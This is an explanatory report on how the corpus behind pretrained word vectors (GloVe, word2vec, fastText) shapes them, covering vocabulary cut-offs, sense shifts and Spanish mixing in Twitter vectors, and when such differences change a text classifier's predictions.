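# How the training corpus changes pretrained word embeddings, and when the difference matters to a classifier

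## What word embeddings are and where the common ones were trained

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns these lists from a large body of text, called a corpus, and gives similar lists to words used in similar contexts. Most software that sorts text into categories, such as spam and not spam, needs numbers as input. Someone building such software with only a few thousand labelled examples can use vectors that a program has already learned from billions of words of other text.

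Research groups and companies release pretrained word vectors. A vector set is one released file, produced by one method from one corpus. The best-known sets were trained on encyclopaedia articles, newswire, web pages and tweets. They differ in which words they contain, which meaning of a word dominates (a sense shift), and how much foreign text is in a corpus that its makers treat as English (language mixing). How much these differences affect a classifier depends on the task.

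### Vectors, cosine similarity and neighbours

Word embeddings build on an observation linguists made in the 1950s, that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with *ongchoi*. A reader who doesn't know the word, but reads that ongchoi is delicious with garlic, goes well over rice and has leaves, will guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard appear in similar sentences.

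The simplest word vector is a row of counts. In Wikipedia text, Jurafsky and Martin count how often *pie*, *data* and *computer* occur near three other words. *Cherry* gets (442, 8, 2), *digital* gets (5, 1683, 1670) and *information* gets (5, 3982, 3325). To compare two rows, the usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(v, w) = \frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

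The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results (the dot product). The bottom line divides by the lengths of the two vectors, so that frequent words don't score higher just because their counts are large. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they have nothing in common. *Digital* and *information* score 0.996, and *cherry* and *information* score 0.018.

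Real count vectors have tens of thousands of columns, most of them zero. Embeddings compress the same information into roughly 25 to 300 numbers, none of which has a readable meaning by itself. Cosine works just as well on embeddings. The words with the highest cosine to a given word are its nearest neighbours, and listing them is the easiest way to see how a vector set represents that word. Stanford NLP, the university's language-processing group, lists the neighbours of *frog* in one of its sets as *frogs*, *toad*, *litoria*, *leptodactylidae*, *rana*, *lizard* and *eleutherodactylus*. Four of those are scientific names for groups of frogs, which is a clue to the kind of text the vectors were trained on.

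### How GloVe turns counts into vectors

Most of the sets that matter here were trained with GloVe, short for Global Vectors. In *GloVe*, Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) split a corpus into words, lowercased them, and kept the 400,000 most frequent (about two million for web text). Any other word is out-of-vocabulary, meaning it has no vector. For Stanford's newer vectors, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, instead kept every word that appeared at least 20 times in their Wikipedia and newswire text, which left 1,291,146 words.

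Next, GloVe passes once through the corpus and counts, for each word, the other vocabulary words within ten places to its left or right. A word *d* places away adds 1/*d* to the count, so an immediate neighbour adds 1 and a word ten places away adds 0.1. The resulting table, X, is very large, and 75–95% of its entries are zero. GloVe makes no further use of the text after this step, so the corpus can affect the vectors only through the vocabulary and this table.

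Raw tallies are a poor guide to meaning, since *water* occurs often near both *ice* and *steam*. Ratios do better. In a corpus of 6 billion words, Pennington and colleagues found *solid* 8.9 times as likely near *ice* as near *steam*, and *gas* only 0.085 times as likely. For *water* the ratio was 1.36 and for *fashion* 0.96, both close to one, so words that fail to tell ice from steam cancel out. They wanted the difference between two word vectors to carry this information. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so it is enough to make the dot product of two vectors match the logarithm of how often the words occur together. GloVe therefore looks for the vectors that make this sum as small as possible:

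$$J = \sum_{i,j=1}^{V} f(X_{ij})\left(w_i^{\top}\tilde{w}_j + b_i + \tilde{b}_j - \log X_{ij}\right)^2$$

The symbols are as follows.

- *V* is the number of words in the vocabulary, and the sum runs over every pair of words *i* and *j*.
- *X<sub>ij</sub>* is the tally for word *j* near word *i*.
- *w<sub>i</sub>* is the vector of word *i*. The vector with a tilde, *w̃<sub>j</sub>*, is a second one that word *j* has in its role as context. The two side by side in the formula mean their dot product.
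- *b<sub>i</sub>* and *b̃<sub>j</sub>* are single numbers, one per word and role, that soak up how common each word is overall.
- *f* is a weight that decides how much each pair matters.

The bracket is the gap between what the vectors predict and what the corpus contains; squaring it punishes large misses. The weight for a count of *x* is either 1 or a power of *x*/100, whichever is smaller:

$$f(x) = \min\left\{1,\ \left(\frac{x}{100}\right)^{0.75}\right\}$$

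A word pair with a co-occurrence count of 1 gets a weight of about 0.03, a count of 10 gets about 0.18, and a count of 100 or more gets 1. Pairs that never occur together get 0 and drop out. Pennington and colleagues chose this weighting because rare co-occurrences are noisy and very common ones would otherwise dominate the sum. They say they chose the exponent 3/4 only because it worked modestly better than 1. Most counts for a word that is rare in the corpus are small, so its vector depends on a few noisy terms with low weights.

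Fitting starts from random numbers and adjusts them until the sum stops shrinking much, making 50 passes through the table for short vectors and 100 for vectors of 300 numbers. The published vector for each word is its two vectors added together. Because of the random start, a second run on the same corpus gives different numbers. That change, or the change caused by a trivial edit to the data, is retraining noise. Any change attributed to a new corpus must be larger than this noise.

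The older method word2vec moves through the text window by window instead of using the table. It trains a small classifier to tell a word's real neighbours from randomly drawn words, and keeps the classifier's weights as vectors. fastText extends word2vec by also learning vectors for pieces of words. With three-letter pieces, *where* is split into `<wh`, `whe`, `her`, `ere` and `re>`, and its vector is the sum of the vectors for these pieces and for the whole word. A word that never occurred in the corpus still gets a vector from its pieces, which helps with misspellings and new words.

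Training settings also change the vectors. Jurafsky and Martin report an experiment by Levy and Goldberg in which the nearest neighbours of *Hogwarts* were other fictional schools when the context window was two words on each side, but included *Dumbledore* and *Malfoy* when it was five. So a difference between a word2vec set and a GloVe set need not come from the corpus.

### The released sets

Stanford NLP distributes six families of GloVe vectors, four from 2014 and two that it added in 2025 under the label 2024.

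| Set | Corpus | Size of corpus (tokens) | Words with a vector | Letter case | Numbers per vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6B (2014) | Wikipedia 2014 and Gigaword 5 | 6 billion | 400,000 | lowercased | 50, 100, 200, 300 |
| 42B (2014) | Common Crawl | 42 billion | 1.9 million | lowercased | 300 |
| 840B (2014) | Common Crawl | 840 billion | 2.2 million | kept | 300 |
| Twitter 27B (2014) | 2 billion tweets | 27 billion | 1.2 million | lowercased | 25, 50, 100, 200 |
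| Wikipedia + Gigaword (2024) | Wikipedia, July 2024, and two copies of Gigaword 5 | 11.9 billion | 1.29 million | lowercased | 50, 100, 200, 300 |
| Dolma (2024) | Part of Dolma: web pages, Reddit, books | 220 billion | 1.2 million | lowercased | 300 |

A token is one occurrence of a word or punctuation mark. Gigaword is an archive of English newswire from 1994 to 2010, Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, and Dolma is an open collection of text for training language models.

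About 74% of the text behind the 2024 Wikipedia and Gigaword vectors is Gigaword news from 2010 or earlier. Wikipedia had roughly doubled in size since 2014, so Carlson and colleagues included Gigaword twice to restore the balance. The Dolma set is a better guide to recent informal English. Its corpus has 87.2 billion tokens from Common Crawl, 60 billion from C4 (another collection of web pages, which ends in 2019), 68.9 billion from Reddit (nearly a third of the total) and 2.3 billion from the out-of-copyright books of Project Gutenberg. There is no new Twitter set.

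Carlson and colleagues, one of whom helped build the 2014 models, write that those models "were not carefully documented" as to exact data versions and preprocessing. The Twitter set is the least documented. Pennington and colleagues describe their Wikipedia, newswire and Common Crawl text, but not the tweets, and Stanford NLP's download page gives the size of the Twitter corpus without its dates or any language filter. Anyone trying to explain an odd Twitter vector therefore has to infer the cause from the vectors themselves.

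The Twitter vectors have at most 200 numbers per word, while most people who use the Wikipedia and Gigaword set take the 300-number version. Swapping one for the other therefore changes the vector length as well as the corpus. A fair comparison uses the same length for both sets, which can be 50, 100 or 200.

Two other releases come up often. Google trained its word2vec vectors on about 100 billion words of Google News, and they cover some 3 million entries, according to the lecture *Word Embeddings (more)* (O'Connor, 2025). The fastText project offers vectors for 157 languages.

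### From vectors to a classifier

A downstream classifier is a model trained on labelled examples with pretrained vectors as its input. The simplest design averages the vectors of the words in a message and passes the result to logistic regression, which weights each number, adds them up and converts the total into a probability. O'Connor notes that on short texts this typically beats logistic regression on plain word counts. Averaging discards word order, so *dog bites man* and *man bites dog* come out identical. A badly placed vector also matters more in short texts, since it makes up a fifth of the average in a five-word message but only 1/500 of it in a 500-word review.

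The alternative is to feed the vectors to a neural network in sentence order. Kim's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (2014) is the standard early example, with a network that slides small pattern detectors along the sequence.

In either design the vectors can stay fixed while the classifier trains (frozen vectors) or change along with it (fine-tuned vectors). Fine-tuning can undo some of the corpus's influence. When Kim fine-tuned on movie-review sentences, *good* ended up closer to *nice* than to *great*, which is arguably right for sentiment, and tokens that started with random vectors, such as the exclamation mark, acquired useful ones. But fine-tuning changes only the vectors of words in the labelled examples, so a word that first appears after training keeps the vector the original corpus gave it. Kim's paper and *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners'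 Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) call frozen vectors "static" and fine-tuned ones "non-static". This report uses "static" in a different sense, defined below.

A program may skip words that have no vector, or give them random or all-zero vectors. Coverage is the share of a task's words that have a vector, and it depends on whether one counts each distinct word once or every occurrence. In *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026), a statistical study of literary texts with the 6B set, fewer than 2% of word occurrences lacked a vector, and these were mostly names, archaic forms and dialect. Coverage would normally be lower if counted over distinct words, because missing words tend to be rare.

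Researchers often compare vector sets by named-entity recognition, the task of finding the names in a text and labelling what kind of thing each one refers to. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, give the example "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", where a correct system marks an organisation, a person and a location. They score systems by F1. Precision (*P*) is the share of the names a system marked that are right, recall (*R*) is the share of the names in the text that it found, and

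$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

The best English system in their 2003 competition had a precision of 88.99% and a recall of 88.54%, for an F1 of 88.76. F1 is low when either precision or recall is low, so perfect precision with 10% recall gives an F1 of only 18. For a classifier that sorts whole messages, F1 is calculated the same way for each category.

Two classifiers with the same F1 score may make errors on different test items. Their prediction disagreement is the share of test items on which their answers differ. One may also do much worse than the other on a slice, a subset of the test items chosen for some property, such as containing slang.

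### Static vectors beside contextual models

All the vectors so far are static, so a word has the same vector in every sentence. *Mouse* the animal and *mouse* the device share one vector, and Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?* that *run* the verb and *run* the noun do too. The shared vector is a compromise that depends on the mix of uses in the corpus. A contextual model, such as BERT, instead uses the surrounding sentence to compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word.

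Contextual models now get most of the field's attention. Nguyen, Sai and Nguyen (2026), in *Tracing the Evolution of Word Embedding Techniques in Natural Language Processing*, classified 149 papers on new embedding methods and found that the odds of a paper being about contextual or sentence-level methods were 6.4 times as high after the release of the language model GPT-3 as before it. Static vectors are still used where computation must be kept low. Looking up a word's vector in a table takes almost no computation, although the table can be large. A table of 400,000 words with 300 numbers each takes up 480 megabytes at the usual four bytes per number. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) presents new static vectors for smartphones and for jobs that involve billions of sentences, and *A Comparative Analysis of Static Word Embeddings for Hungarian* (2025) also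 argues for static vectors because they need less computation.

Today, fastText is probably used most heavily to filter text for language models. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, used fastText classifiers to sort its entire web corpus into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality. In *MoganBert-TR*, Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026) needed to filter Turkish web pages by quality. Their BERT classifier processed about 96.5 documents a second, while a fastText classifier they trained to imitate it processed about 8,880 and agreed with it on 94.4% of a batch that BERT had not seen before.

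These filters are weaker evidence for the importance of pretrained vectors than they appear. The fastText classifier is separate from the fastText vector sets. It averages word vectors, as *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016) explains, but it normally learns them from its own labelled examples. Yılmaz and colleagues first tried pretrained vectors, and that version removed legitimate short texts. They then changed both the vectors and the training labels, so it is hard to say which caused the errors.

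Pretrained vectors and their training corpora matter more directly in research that uses word vectors as tools. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (Plisiecki, 2026) reviews social science work that uses the geometry of word vectors to trace gender and ethnic stereotypes over time. *From sunblock to softblock* (2026), a study of new words in published writing and on social media, uses separate word2vec vectors trained on historical and modern text. Researchers can decode facts such as a city's coordinates from a language model's internal activations, which some take as a sign that the model has an internal picture of the world. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) shows that static vectors support much of the same decoding, though the language models keep clear advantages on several tests.

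## Why a different corpus gives a word a different vector

GloVe fits its vectors to a table of word co-occurrence counts, so a new corpus changes the vectors by changing the table. word2vec never builds a table, which makes the effect of a new corpus harder to see. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) showed that word2vec implicitly compresses a table too, and derived the table's entries.

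### The table behind word2vec

In its usual form, word2vec takes each pair of neighbouring words in the corpus and draws *k* random words to set against it. Training raises the dot product of the real pair and lowers the dot products with the random words. For a word *w* and a context word *c* whose vectors have dot product *x*, training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$\ell(w,c) = \#(w,c)\,\log\sigma(x) + k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\log\sigma(-x)$$

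Here #(*w*,*c*) is how often the pair occurs, #(*w*) and #(*c*) are how often each word occurs in any pair, |*D*| is the total number of pairs, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1+e<sup>−x</sup>) turns any number into a probability. The left-hand term pulls *x* up, once for each real occurrence of the pair. The right-hand term pulls it down, once for each time the pair should come up in the random draws. The pulls balance when #(*w*,*c*)·σ(−*x*) equals *k*·#(*w*)#(*c*)/|*D*|·σ(*x*). Since σ(*x*)/σ(−*x*) = e<sup>x</sup>, the best dot product is

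$$w \cdot c = \log\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)} - \log k$$

The first part is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the two words, which is the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than chance predicts. In an invented corpus of a million pairs, *solo* occurs in 1,000 pairs and *guitar* in 2,000, so chance predicts 2 pairs of *solo* with *guitar*. If there are 20, the PMI is log 10, or 2.30, and with *k* = 5 the dot product should be 0.69. In another corpus with the same totals but only 2 such pairs, the PMI is 0 and the dot product should be −1.61.

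GloVe fits nearly the same target, because its constants for each word can absorb the difference between the raw counts and PMI. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) gives both methods the same target, the logarithm of the ratio above, apart from these constants. So the predictions below should hold for both.

The derivation assumes that every dot product can take any value. As *InfiniteWalk* (2020) points out, that requires vectors at least as long as the vocabulary. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words, and nobody uses vectors that long. With shorter vectors, training can't fit every pair exactly, and it sacrifices accuracy on rare pairs first. In Levy and Goldberg's measurements with *k* = 5, word2vec fell short of the best possible value of its objective by 39.3% with 100 numbers per word, 36.0% with 500 and 7.1% with 1,000. A pair that never occurs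 has a PMI of minus infinity, which no vectors can match. The theory therefore predicts the direction in which a vector will move better than it predicts the distance.

### Words that are rare in one corpus

The simplest effect occurs before training, when the makers of a vector set drop words that fall below their frequency threshold. Wilson and Schakel (2015), in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, counted about 2 million distinct word forms in 482 million words of English Wikipedia. Nearly half of the forms occurred only once. Their cut-off of 128 occurrences kept 81,117 forms, about 4%, including *smartly* but not *waffling*.

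A word gets a vector only if it appears in the corpus often enough to meet a cut-off, and its expected count is its rate of use multiplied by the size of the corpus. A slang word that Wikipedia's editors use once in 100 million words needs 2 billion words of Wikipedia to reach a cut-off of 20, while a much smaller collection of tweets might contain it thousands of times. A higher cut-off can leave fewer words even when the corpus is larger. Levy and Goldberg dropped words seen fewer than 100 times in 1.5 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and kept 189,533. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) used twice as much Wikipedia text but a cut-off of 1,000, and kept 68,430.

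A word that clears the threshold in both corpora can still get different vectors because it is more common in one of them. Wilson and Schakel showed this by editing a corpus, replacing each occurrence of a word such as *squad* at random with one of several made-up words, so that SQUAD_1 took about half the occurrences, SQUAD_2 about a quarter, and so on. All the made-up words had the same contexts, apart from chance, yet the direction of their vectors changed steadily as frequency fell, and the vectors got shorter.

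Wilson and Schakel also inserted extra copies of a word at random places in the text, as a crude kind of noise. The word's vector shrank, but its direction changed only moderately until every occurrence was random, when it became roughly perpendicular to the original. They used one variant of word2vec with 100 numbers per word, so the size of these effects in GloVe is an open question.

The mix of subjects in a corpus also affects word vectors, even for words with a single meaning. Freyaldenhoven models each document as a mixture of topics. In an idealised embedding, the distance between two words' vectors then depends on how differently the words are spread over the topics and how much the documents differ from each other in topic. If every document in a corpus gives about the same space to sport, the difference between sporting and non-sporting words adds little to the distance between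 their vectors. The same holds for word2vec up to a bounded distortion, on the unrealistic assumption that every pair of words occurs together at least once.

### Words with more than one sense

We can use the PMI result to work out how a static vector compromises between a word's senses. Suppose the river sense of *bank* occurs *r* times for every occurrence of the money sense, with *r* below 1. *Overdraft* occurs only near the money sense, so its count with *bank* is the same as it would be if the money sense had its own spelling. But *bank* as a whole is 1 + *r* times as common as the money sense, so we expect more co-occurrences by chance, and the PMI is lower by log(1 + *r*). For a word that occurs only near the river sense, the PMI is lower by log(1 + 1/*r*) than if the river sense had its own spelling.

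One vector must now fit both sets of neighbours. Arora and colleagues show that the best compromise is approximately

$$v \approx \left(1 - c_1\log(1+r)\right)v_1 + \left(1 - c_2\log(1+1/r)\right)v_2$$

where *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub> are the vectors the common and the rare sense would have had as separate words, and *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are small constants. Because the penalty grows only with a logarithm, a rare sense keeps more weight than its share of uses. At *r* = 0.01 the logarithm is still only 4.6.

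The argument needs several assumptions:

- The original vectors fit the PMI values exactly.
- The two senses have no neighbours in common, and their vectors are perpendicular.
- All other words' vectors stay where they are.
- The common sense is not more frequent than the rare one by a factor larger than the number of dimensions, typically 300. Beyond that, the rare sense fades.

Arora and colleagues tested the formula by merging pairs of unrelated words into single artificial words and training a vector for each. The new vector lay very close to the plane containing the original two words' vectors, with an average cosine of 0.97. The more common word's weight stayed near 1, and the rarer word's weight fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the frequency ratio.

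The paper's 2018 version has a simpler rule that weights each sense by its share of the word's uses. The proof assumes that text comes from a slow random walk through subjects, that the other vectors stay fixed and that the corpus grows without limit.

In *Probing for Semantic Classes*, Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019) tested how much a rare sense contributes to a word's vector. They used Wikipedia's links to separate real senses, such as *apple* the fruit and *Apple* the company, and trained a vector for each sense. They then combined these vectors, weighting the senses either equally or by frequency, and trained classifiers to recover all of a word's senses from its vector. With 400-dimensional vectors, equal weights gave an F1 of 0.834 and frequency weights 0.753. Ordinary word2vec vectors fell in between, at 0.786, which fits a rare sense weighing more than its share of uses but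 less than an equal part. Recovery from the ordinary vectors dropped sharply for senses that made up less than about 30% of a word's uses.

Both rules give more weight to a word's more common sense. If that sense differs between Wikipedia and Twitter, the word's vector moves towards different neighbours.

### Spellings shared by two languages

Neither word2vec nor GloVe uses information about which language a sentence is in. If Spanish text gets into an English corpus, the Spanish and English uses of *solo* share one vector, as two senses of an English word would. The two uses are close in meaning, since Spanish *solo* means "only" or "alone", but the vector depends on the neighbouring words, which are in different languages. The assumption that the senses share no neighbours probably holds better here than for two senses within English, though not perfectly, because *no*, *me* and *a* are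 words in both languages.

Suppose the English and Spanish uses of *solo* have perpendicular vectors of length 1. If 95% of the uses are English and each vector is weighted by its share of uses, the combined vector is 0.95 times the English vector plus 0.05 times the Spanish one. Its length is √(0.95² + 0.05²), or about 0.951. Its cosine is therefore about 0.999 with the English vector (0.95/0.951) and about 0.05 with the Spanish one. The table also gives the cosines under the logarithmic rule, with both constants set to 0.2 for illustration.

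| English / Spanish share of uses | Weights by share: cosine with English, Spanish | Logarithmic weights: cosine with English, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| 95 / 5 | 0.999, 0.05 | 0.93, 0.38 |
| 55 / 45 | 0.77, 0.63 | 0.72, 0.69 |
| 45 / 55 | 0.63, 0.77 | 0.69, 0.72 |
| 30 / 70 | 0.39, 0.92 | 0.63, 0.77 |

The two rules differ most when only a small share of a word's uses are in Spanish. Under the logarithmic rule, 5% is enough to shift the vector noticeably.

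Under both rules the crossover comes at one half, where the list of nearest neighbours switches from one language to the other. Suppose the English candidates for the list all have a cosine of 0.8 with the English vector and 0 with the Spanish one, and the Spanish candidates the reverse. With weights by share, at 55% English and 45% Spanish, the English candidates score 0.62 and the Spanish ones 0.51, so the whole list is English. At 45/55 the scores swap and the whole list is Spanish, although the two *solo* vectors have a cosine of 0.98 with each other. Moving from 95/5 to 60/40 changes the vector much more (the vectors at those two mixes have a cosine of 0.86) but doesn't change the list. A neighbour list is therefore a poor measure of how far a vector has moved. Real candidates vary in closeness, so real lists will be mixed near the crossover, and the crossover can shift. If the Spanish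 candidates had a cosine of 0.9 with the Spanish vector and the English ones 0.6 with the English vector, the list would switch once Spanish reached 40%.

A word's vector depends on the Spanish share of the word's uses, which can be far higher than the Spanish share of the corpus. Suppose *solo* occurs 20 times per million words in English and 2,000 times per million in Spanish (again invented). About 5% of its uses are Spanish if Spanish makes up 0.05% of the corpus, and about two-thirds are if Spanish makes up 2%.

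### Why a prediction may stay the same

Different vectors don't guarantee that a classifier will give different answers, partly because much of the difference between two vector sets can be a rotation. Training fits only dot products, which don't change when every vector is rotated in the same way, so two runs can produce quite different numbers for the same arrangement of words.

A linear classifier scores a message by the dot product of its weights θ with the message vector *m*. If a rotation *U* turns every message vector, the weights *U*θ give the same scores, because (*U*θ)·(*Um*) = θ·*m*. Most classifiers also have an L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights, which keeps the weights small. Rotation doesn't change that sum, so the best weights rotate with the data and every prediction stays the same. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026)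 proves a version of this for logistic regression that starts from zero weights and follows the gradient in tiny steps. According to *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024), the result also holds for neural networks trained by gradient descent, if the first layer is fully connected and its random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction.

The protection against rotation fails with an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights. The weights (1, 0) have a sum of 1, but rotating them 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), with a sum of 1.41. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) studies the L1 and L2 penalties for logistic regression, and *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) makes the same distinction between them. Rescaling each input column separately also breaks the protection.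 The protection covers only the part of the difference that is a rotation, so if *solo* has moved from English neighbors to Spanish ones, no rotation of the whole space will undo that.

Averaging the word vectors in a message also reduces the effect of a change in one of them. In the invented example, going from 95/5 to 30/70 with weights by share moves *solo* by 0.92, but it moves the average of a twelve-word message by only a twelfth of that, 0.08. Suppose the classifier gives the message a log-odds score of 1, a probability of 73%. To flip the answer, the change in *solo* alone would have to lower the score by more than 12 points before averaging.

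A shift in one word's vector moves the average much more in a three-word message than in a long one. The average also moves more when several words shift together, as they will if Spanish has affected many shared spellings at once. Some systems give rare words extra weight in the average. Kim's network keeps the strongest response of each pattern detector instead of averaging, so a single word can determine a feature's value.

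The classifier also learns new weights for the new vectors. Freyaldenhoven proves that if documents are mixtures of topics, the expected average of a document's word vectors is a linear function of its topic mixture, for any word vectors, even random ones. So when the label depends on the general subject and the texts are long, two quite different vector sets can both supply what the classifier needs, provided different topic mixtures still have different expected averages. The argument is weaker for short messages, whose averages can be far from the expected one. Relearning the weights can't help with a word that has no vector or is missing from the labelled examples. If someone swaps the vector file without retraining the classifier, even a pure rotation of the vectors would ruin its predictions.

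Many tasks also need only the common senses of words. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues tried their combined vectors on five classification tasks and found that weighting senses by frequency did slightly better than ordinary vectors, while weighting them equally usually did worse. On movie-review sentiment, accuracy was 72.0% with frequency weights, 71.4% with ordinary vectors and 68.8% with equal weights. With equal weights, one classifier labelled *Friday* as a place, because there is a Friday Mountain. These results suggest that losing a rare sense often does little harm, but a corpus may still be a poor choice if the sense the task needs is rare in it.

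Fine-tuning is the last chance to correct a vector that doesn't suit the task, but the vector of a word that appears only twice in the labelled examples barely changes from its pretrained value.

These protections are weakest when the affected word decides the label. Suppose a classifier picks out messages about music, and *solo* is the only clue in the message "her solo drops friday". With mostly English vectors, *solo* sits near *guitar* and *album*, so what the classifier learned from those words carries over to it. With the 30/70 vector, much less carries over. If the labelled examples include many music messages with *solo*, a classifier on frozen vectors may learn to treat the Spanish direction as a sign of music, and then label Spanish messages about football as music too. If they include few, it will probably miss the message.

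## Comparing a word's nearest neighbours in Wikipedia and Twitter vectors

Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan (2019), in *Embedding Comparator*, compared Stanford's publicly available Twitter vectors with its Wikipedia and newswire vectors. The nearest neighbours of *solo* fit its English meaning in the Wikipedia and newswire set, but are related to Spanish words in the Twitter set. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Lexical Comparison Between Wikipedia and Twitter Corpora by Using Word Embeddings*, compared Wikipedia with tweets by training their own word2vec vectors on each.

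### Mapping tweets onto Wikipedia

Each training run can rotate the vector space differently, so Tan and colleagues couldn't directly measure the distance between the Wikipedia and Twitter vectors for *ill*. Instead, they treated Wikipedia and Twitter as if they were two languages and used a method from machine translation, where researchers had found that a single matrix can roughly map English word vectors onto Spanish ones.

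1. They took all 3,776,418 articles of English Wikipedia and 263,572,856 tweets from November 2013 to March 2015, keeping only tweets whose language field was English. They deleted retweets, web addresses, user mentions and the # sign of hashtags.
2. They trained word2vec on each corpus separately, with 300 numbers per word and a window of ten words. The two corpora had 505,121 words in common.
3. From the 1,000 commonest shared words they learned a matrix *M* that moves each word's vector in one set, *a<sub>i</sub>*, as close as possible to its vector in the other, *b<sub>i</sub>*:

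$$\min_M \sum_{i=1}^{1000} \lVert a_i M - b_i \rVert^2$$

4. They applied *M* to the rest of the shared words and calculated the cosine between each moved vector and the word's actual vector in the other set.
5. They corrected for frequency. Common words had higher cosines on average than rare ones, so they sorted the shared words by the number of tweets containing them, cut the list into groups of 1,000, and compared each word with the median word of its group:

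$$D(t) = \cos(\text{median word}) - \cos(t)$$

A word with a positive *D* differs more between the corpora than at least half of the words of similar frequency. Tan and colleagues selected several common words with a large *D*. The table lists six of them, with some of their nearest neighbours in each set of vectors.

| Word | In tweets | In Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| bc | *because*, *bcuz*, *cuz* (short for "because") | *bce*, *hellenistic*, *ptolemaic* (a date) |
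| ill | *imma*, *will*, *youll* ("I'll") | *sick*, *unwell*, *bedridden* (unhealthy) |
| miss | *love*, *misss*, *imiss* (to long for someone) | *pageant*, *pageants* (a beauty-contest title) |
| cameron | *cam*, *followmecam* (a YouTube personality) | *duncan*, *mckay*, *gillies* (Scottish names) |
| yup | *yep*, *yeah*, *yupp* ("yes") | *yupik*, *tlingit*, *nunivak* (peoples and places of Alaska) |
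| taurus | *capricorn*, *sagittarius*, *pisces*, *gemini*, *scorpio* (a star sign) | *poniatovii*, *scorpio*, *subcompact*, *sagittarius*, *chevette* (a constellation and a car) |

These differences have several causes. *Miss* and *taurus* have the same dictionary meanings on Twitter as anywhere else, but people there use one meaning far more than the others. *Cameron* refers to different people in the two corpora. The differences for *ill* and *yup* may be due to punctuation. *Ill* is a neighbour of *youll* only because it is *I'll* without the apostrophe, which either the tweeter left out or a program removed. The Wikipedia *yup* is probably the first half of *Yup'ik*, cut at the apostrophe. If so, a different rule for splitting text into words would remove part of the difference without changing the corpus.

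Tan and colleagues checked their distances against a measure that doesn't involve the matrix. For each of the 5,000 commonest words on Twitter they listed its 50 nearest neighbours in each set and calculated the rank-biased overlap of the two lists, *A* and *B*:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-\varphi)\sum_{k} \varphi^{\,k-1}\,\frac{|A_{1:k} \cap B_{1:k}|}{k}, \qquad \varphi = 0.9$$

The fraction is the share of the top *k* words that the two lists have in common. For *taurus* it is 0 at the first three depths, 1/4 at the fourth, once *sagittarius* has appeared in both lists, and 2/5 at the fifth, once *scorpio* has too. The formula averages these shares and gives each depth 10% less weight than the one before, so the first ten depths carry about 65% of the weight.

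Words with a large adjusted distance had little overlap, as Tan and colleagues expected. This shows that the matrix didn't create the pattern. But many words had no overlap at all, so the researchers plotted averages over a sliding window of 100 words, and we can learn little about any one word from a trend in averages. Both measures also use the same two sets of vectors, so if a word has a poor vector because it is rare in Wikipedia, both will show a difference in use. No human judged whether the words the method picked out were really used differently.

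### Comparing the released GloVe sets

Boggust and colleagues built a tool for comparing any two sets of vectors, and one of their case studies used the sets that people actually download. They took the 100-number versions of Stanford's Wikipedia and newswire set and its Twitter set, kept the 10,000 most frequent words of each, and compared the 3,303 words that were in both lists. Each word's score is the Jaccard similarity of its neighbour lists, *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub>, which by default contain 50 words each:

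$$J = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}$$

If the lists share 25 words, the two together contain 75 different words and the score is 1/3. Two random lists of 50 from this vocabulary would share fewer than one word on average. The tool sorts the words by score, with the least similar first.

The examples that Boggust and colleagues report from the bottom of the ranking are of three kinds.

- **Slang and shorthand:** *bc*, *bout* and *def*. In the Wikipedia and newswire set *def* is near *beats*, *canada* and *usa*, because sports reports use it for "defeated". In the Twitter set it is near *definitely* and *probably*.
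- **Language mixing:** *era*, *dale* and *solo*. All three are also everyday Spanish words (*era* means "was", and *dale* is roughly "go on"), and in the Twitter set their neighbours are related to Spanish.
- **Sense shift:** *swift* and *galaxy*. The adjective *swift* gives way to Taylor Swift, and the galaxy in space to Samsung's Galaxy phones.

The neighbours of *fernando* were much the same in both sets of vectors. Boggust and colleagues attribute this to the word being a name with no other meaning.

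The two studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the result.

| | Tan and colleagues | Boggust and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | word2vec, 300 numbers, trained for the study | GloVe, 100 numbers, released by Stanford |
| Tweets | 264 million, labelled English | 2 billion, language filter unknown |
| Edited text | Wikipedia | Wikipedia and newswire |
| Words compared | 505,121 | 3,303 |
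| Measure | Cosine after mapping | Overlap of 50 neighbours |
| Treatment of frequency | Comparison with equally common words | Only words common in both sets |

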